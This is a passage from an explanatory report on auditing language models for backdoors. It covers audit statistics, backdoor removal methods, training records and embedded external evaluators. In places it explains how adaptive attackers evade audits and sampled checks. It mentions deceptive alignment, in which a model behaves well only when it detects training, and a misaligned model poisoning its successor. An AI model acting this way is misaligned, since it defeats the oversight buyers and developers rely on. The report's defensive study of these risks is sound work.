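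A better dictionary, a nonlinear readout or a more suitable set of prompts can separate overlapping features. But where a white-box theorem applies, no efficient procedure, including training an SAE, can reliably reveal the backdoor from the model's weights and the auditor's own prompts. Recording more activations may not help either, because the model has a fixed number of weights.

Superposition also arises without anyone intending it, whereas the backdoors in these theorems require an attacker who makes secret random choices and controls the weights or the training. A supplier could meet these conditions, but someone who can only place poisoned text on the web could not, and the theorems don't cover an objective that emerged by accident. Christiano and colleagues are interested in the accidental case, and use backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well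 only when it detects signs that it is in training. They point out that a developer worried about this can examine the whole training process and all of its data, which may reveal the trigger even if the finished model is obfuscated. In their circuit construction, for example, a defender who had the original secret key could easily detect the trigger.

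## Deciding and reporting when nothing has been found

Audits will often end without finding anything, and the buyer still has to decide whether to use the model. How much a clean result should reassure the buyer depends on the audit's recall, its false positive rate, and how likely a backdoor was before the audit.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that 1% of models like the one on offer have a backdoor, and that an audit has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. Of 10,000 such models, 100 have a backdoor and 9,900 are clean. The audit flags 80 of the backdoored models and 495 of the clean ones. It clears the other 20 backdoored models and 9,405 clean ones, so the probability that a cleared model has a backdoor is

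20 / (20 + 9,405) ≈ 0.2%.

The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is 80 / (80 + 495), or about 14%. About six out of seven flagged models are therefore clean, so a buyer shouldn't accuse a supplier based on a flag alone. The auditor's next step is to look for an input that triggers the payload, since finding one would confirm the backdoor.

If the supplier is an adaptive attacker who has cut the audit's recall to 10%, the audit clears 90 of the 100 backdoored models. The probability of a backdoor after a clean result is then 90 / (90 + 9,405), or about 0.95%, so the buyer has learned almost nothing from the audit.

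The 1% is only an illustration, and a buyer will rarely have good evidence for any particular figure. The table shows how the results change with the starting probability, at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Before the audit | Clean result, 80% recall | Clean result, 10% recall | Positive result, 80% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.09% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.95% | 14% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 9.5% | 64% |

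An auditor can avoid choosing a starting probability by reporting how much a clean result changes the odds:

odds after = odds before × (1 − recall) / (1 − false positive rate).

The multiplier is 0.21 at 80% recall and 0.95 at 10%. Recall counts every missed backdoor, whether overlapping features hid it or its trigger never came up, so the formula doesn't depend on why the audit fails.

Often the buyer doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect. If half of the 100 backdoors came from ordinary attackers and half from adaptive ones, the audit would miss 10 of the ordinary attackers' backdoors and 45 of the adaptive attackers'. The probability that a model has a backdoor after a clean result would be about 0.6%, and 82% of the remaining backdoors would come from adaptive attackers. A buyer who wants to reduce the risk further should therefore spend any additional money on measures that work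 against adaptive attackers.

A second audit helps only if it can catch backdoors that the first one misses. If two audits each have 80% recall and their errors are independent, passing both lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.04%. But if the trigger appears in neither audit's prompts, no method that reads activations will detect the backdoor.

The recall figure is itself an estimate. Suppose an audit catches all 56 models in a test set the size of *AuditBench*. The highest miss rate *m* that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, satisfies

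(1 − *m*)⁵⁶ = 0.05,

which gives *m* ≈ 5%. No published audit has come close to this on *AuditBench*. The limit also assumes 56 independent tests, while *AuditBench* has 14 behaviours in four versions each. If the four versions of a behaviour are always caught or missed together, the set amounts to 14 tests and the limit rises to 19%. And in either case it applies only to backdoors like those tested.

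Using the model is worthwhile for the buyer if the expected harm from a backdoor, *p* × *H*, is less than *C*, the cost of going without the model. Here *p* is the probability of a backdoor and *H* is the harm it would cause. Before the audit, *p* is 1%, so *H* must be less than 100 times *C*. A clean result raises that limit to about 470 times *C* if the audit has 80% recall, but only to 105 times *C* if it has 10%. The buyer can also reduce *H* directly, for example by having a person review the model's code before anyone runs it.

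### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the cryptographers who proved that undetectable backdoors exist later looked for a way to remove backdoors from a model without having to detect them, and without harming the model if it had none. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical tax authority that buys a model to pick out fraudulent returns. The supplier has secretly built the model so that a tiny change to any return, such as writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street", gets the return approved, and it sells this service to tax evaders.

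Their defence avoids asking the model about the suspicious input at all. It works out the answer from the model's answers to other inputs, which is possible if the correct answers follow a simple enough rule. When the rule is close to a linear function, the defender handles an input *x*\* as follows:

1. Pick two random points that lie on a straight line with *x*\*, in such a way that each point on its own looks like a random ordinary input.
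2. Ask the model for its answers at both points.
3. Extend the straight line through the two answers back to *x*\*, and read off the value there.
4. Repeat with new points and take the median.

For instance, if the model outputs 7 at a distance of 2 from *x*\* and 10 at a distance of 3, the value at *x*\* should be 1. A backdoored model might output 100 at *x*\*, but the defender never queries the model at that point.

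The attacker can corrupt the model's answers at *x*\* and everywhere near it, but corrupting the answers on many ordinary inputs would visibly lower the model's accuracy. If 1% of inputs have corrupted answers, both points are uncorrupted at least 98% of the time, and taking the median filters out the rest. Randomised smoothing, an older defence, averages the model's answers at points close to *x*\*, so it fails against an attacker who corrupts that whole neighbourhood.

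The team's guarantee is that the defender ends up with essentially the same answer whichever accurate model the supplier delivered. The attacker may control the whole model, know the defence, and choose *x*\*. (In the game studied by Christiano and colleagues, the trigger had to be random.) The defender can check the model's accuracy with a modest number of labelled examples, so the only thing to take on trust is that the correct answers follow the assumed rule. The team proved versions of the guarantee for three kinds of rule:

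| Correct answers are close to | What the defender gets | Main cost or condition |
|---|---|---|
| A linear function of *n* variables | One answer at a time | Errors can grow in proportion to *n* |
| A polynomial of degree *d* | One answer at a time | Errors can grow by a factor of about (*nd*²)ᵈ |
| A "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs | A complete clean model | Needs labelled examples |

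The two random points tend to be far from *x*\*, so a small error in the model's answer at either point tilts the line and causes a larger error at *x*\*. With 100 variables, the basic linear version needs the model's ordinary answers to be accurate to within 1/2,000 of the error the buyer can tolerate. Errors grow much more for polynomials, and the team shows that some growth is unavoidable.

A Fourier-heavy function is a sum of simple patterns, each with a substantial weight. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. The defender uses the suspect model to find which patterns matter, then re-estimates their weights from fresh examples, so the result contains nothing that the attacker chose.

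This defence doesn't examine the model's internals, so neither superposition nor the cryptographic methods that rule out detection can defeat it. But nobody has shown that a chatbot's correct replies follow any of these rules, and the team calls its results preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real systems. The defence also relies on the model being right on most inputs, so it wouldn't remove a hidden objective that affects a large share of ordinary replies.

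### Clean fine-tuning, signed weights and training records

A buyer who holds a model's weights can try to remove any backdoor by clean fine-tuning, which is further training on trusted data, but results have been mixed. Fine-tuning alone only partly disabled the speech backdoor in *Fine-Pruning*, and it did not reliably change Anthropic's sleeper agents. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether this worked, but a developer can measure how often its procedure removes backdoors from model organisms, just as it measures an audit's recall.

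A signed cryptographic hash, or checksum, is a short fingerprint of a model's weights. It guards against later changes to the weights but not against a dishonest supplier. Hashes are also useful in auditing because an audit applies only to the weights the auditor tested. If the auditor publishes the hash of those weights, a buyer can check that the delivered model is the same one. A customer who uses a model over the internet has no file to check and has to trust that the provider hasn't changed it.

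A supplier could also log the hash of every dataset, the code, the random numbers and a series of versions of the model saved during training. An auditor with access to all of these could repeat the training between two saved versions and see whether the result matches. Checking a random sample takes much less computation than repeating everything, but it can miss a brief intervention. If the log divides training into 1,000 stretches and the supplier tampered with one, repeating 50 of them has a 5% chance of including it. If the supplier tampered with 50, the chance of including at least one is about 93%. Runs without tampering can also differ slightly on different hardware because of rounding, so the auditor has to allow some mismatch, and a small change to the weights could fall within that margin.

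A matching result shows that the supplier trained on the recorded data, but not that the data is clean. Against a data poisoner, records are most useful once someone has found a trigger, because investigators can then trace the poisoned examples and identify other models trained on them. Against an insider, records help only if the insider can't edit them. A dishonest supplier could write a false log, so a buyer would want an outside witness to the training, or a cryptographic proof that the supplier followed the agreed procedure.

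| Measure | Data poisoner | Insider at the developer | Dishonest supplier | Accidental objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal without detection | Yes, for simple tasks | Yes, for simple tasks | Yes, for simple tasks | Only if it affects few inputs |
| Clean fine-tuning | Sometimes | Sometimes | No assurance | Sometimes |
| Signed weights and hashes | No | Only for changes after signing | No | No |
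| Training records | Help to trace the poison | Yes, if the insider can't edit them | Only with an outside witness | Help to find the cause |

### What data screening can miss

Even with honest records, someone has to recognise bad data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic, October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

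In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), two classifiers that read training text for harmful content flagged between 76% and 99% of the examples in two openly harmful datasets, but at most 2.25% in any of the datasets the researchers were studying. Some of those studied datasets made the model misaligned and others did not. The classifiers were good at recognising harmful text, but the harm here came from the training's effect on the model.

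*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke et al., 2026) found that adding clean examples can strengthen the effect of poisoned ones, so an auditor can't dismiss suspicious examples just because they make up a small share of the data. Auditors should measure the recall of a data screen, as they would for any other part of an audit, and test it on data known to change a model's behaviour as well as data that looks harmful.

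### What outside evaluators can see

Most buyers can't inspect a leading company's training data or weights, so they depend on evaluators who can. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. By then the company may have used the model internally for some time, and a misaligned model could already have tried to poison its successor. Models may also be able to tell that they are being tested.

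Anthropic offers the widest access announced so far. Since October 2026, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have had workspace at the company and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Anthropic decides what falls within those categories.

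METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report from November, shows how much these redactions can matter, although it concerned how far AI is speeding up the company's research, not backdoors. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland declined to provide the missing material but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

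OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, the company named four assessors, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that give them selected models, saved versions from training, and relevant training data.
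- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using saved versions of the model and monitoring records.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will examine models' internals, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. It can read models' unedited reasoning, including that of at least one model used only inside the company.

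Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes this access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the programme falls far short of what the company had promised.

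The training data is probably the most valuable part of all this for finding hidden objectives, since the winning teams in Anthropic's auditing game had it and the losing team did not. But the assessments at OpenAI mainly concern misalignment that arises in training, so a clean report from them would be little evidence that no insider had planted a backdoor. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions, a practice any auditor could copy.

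### A model integrity statement

An auditor who has found nothing should report it in a form that lets the buyer do the calculations above. That means identifying the exact weights, naming the attackers considered, and giving recall separately for each. The statement should also list what the auditor asked for and didn't get. Here is an example for an imaginary fine-tuned model, with invented figures:

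> The auditors found no backdoor in the weights with the published hash. This statement applies only to those weights, not to later fine-tuning or other software that uses the model. The auditors had the weights and the public base model, but the supplier declined their request for the fine-tuning data. They compared the two models' weights and activations, searched the latents and reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder, and tested the model's behaviour on 200,000 prompts. Before the audit, they fixed their methods and thresholds and tried them on models they had not seen. They flagged 48 of 60 models with backdoors from poisoned fine-tuning data (80% recall; at least 69% with 95% confidence), and 6 of 60 models backdoored by an independent team that knew the methods and tried to defeat them (10% recall). They also flagged 5 of 100 ordinary fine-tuned models (5% false positives). The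 clean result therefore cuts the odds of a backdoor from poisoned fine-tuning data to about a fifth of what they were, but leaves the odds of a backdoor planted by a supplier who knows these methods almost unchanged. The auditors do not claim that the model is free of backdoors, and their comparisons could not reveal a backdoor that the base model shares. They have not measured how often their methods find hidden objectives, and make no claim about them.
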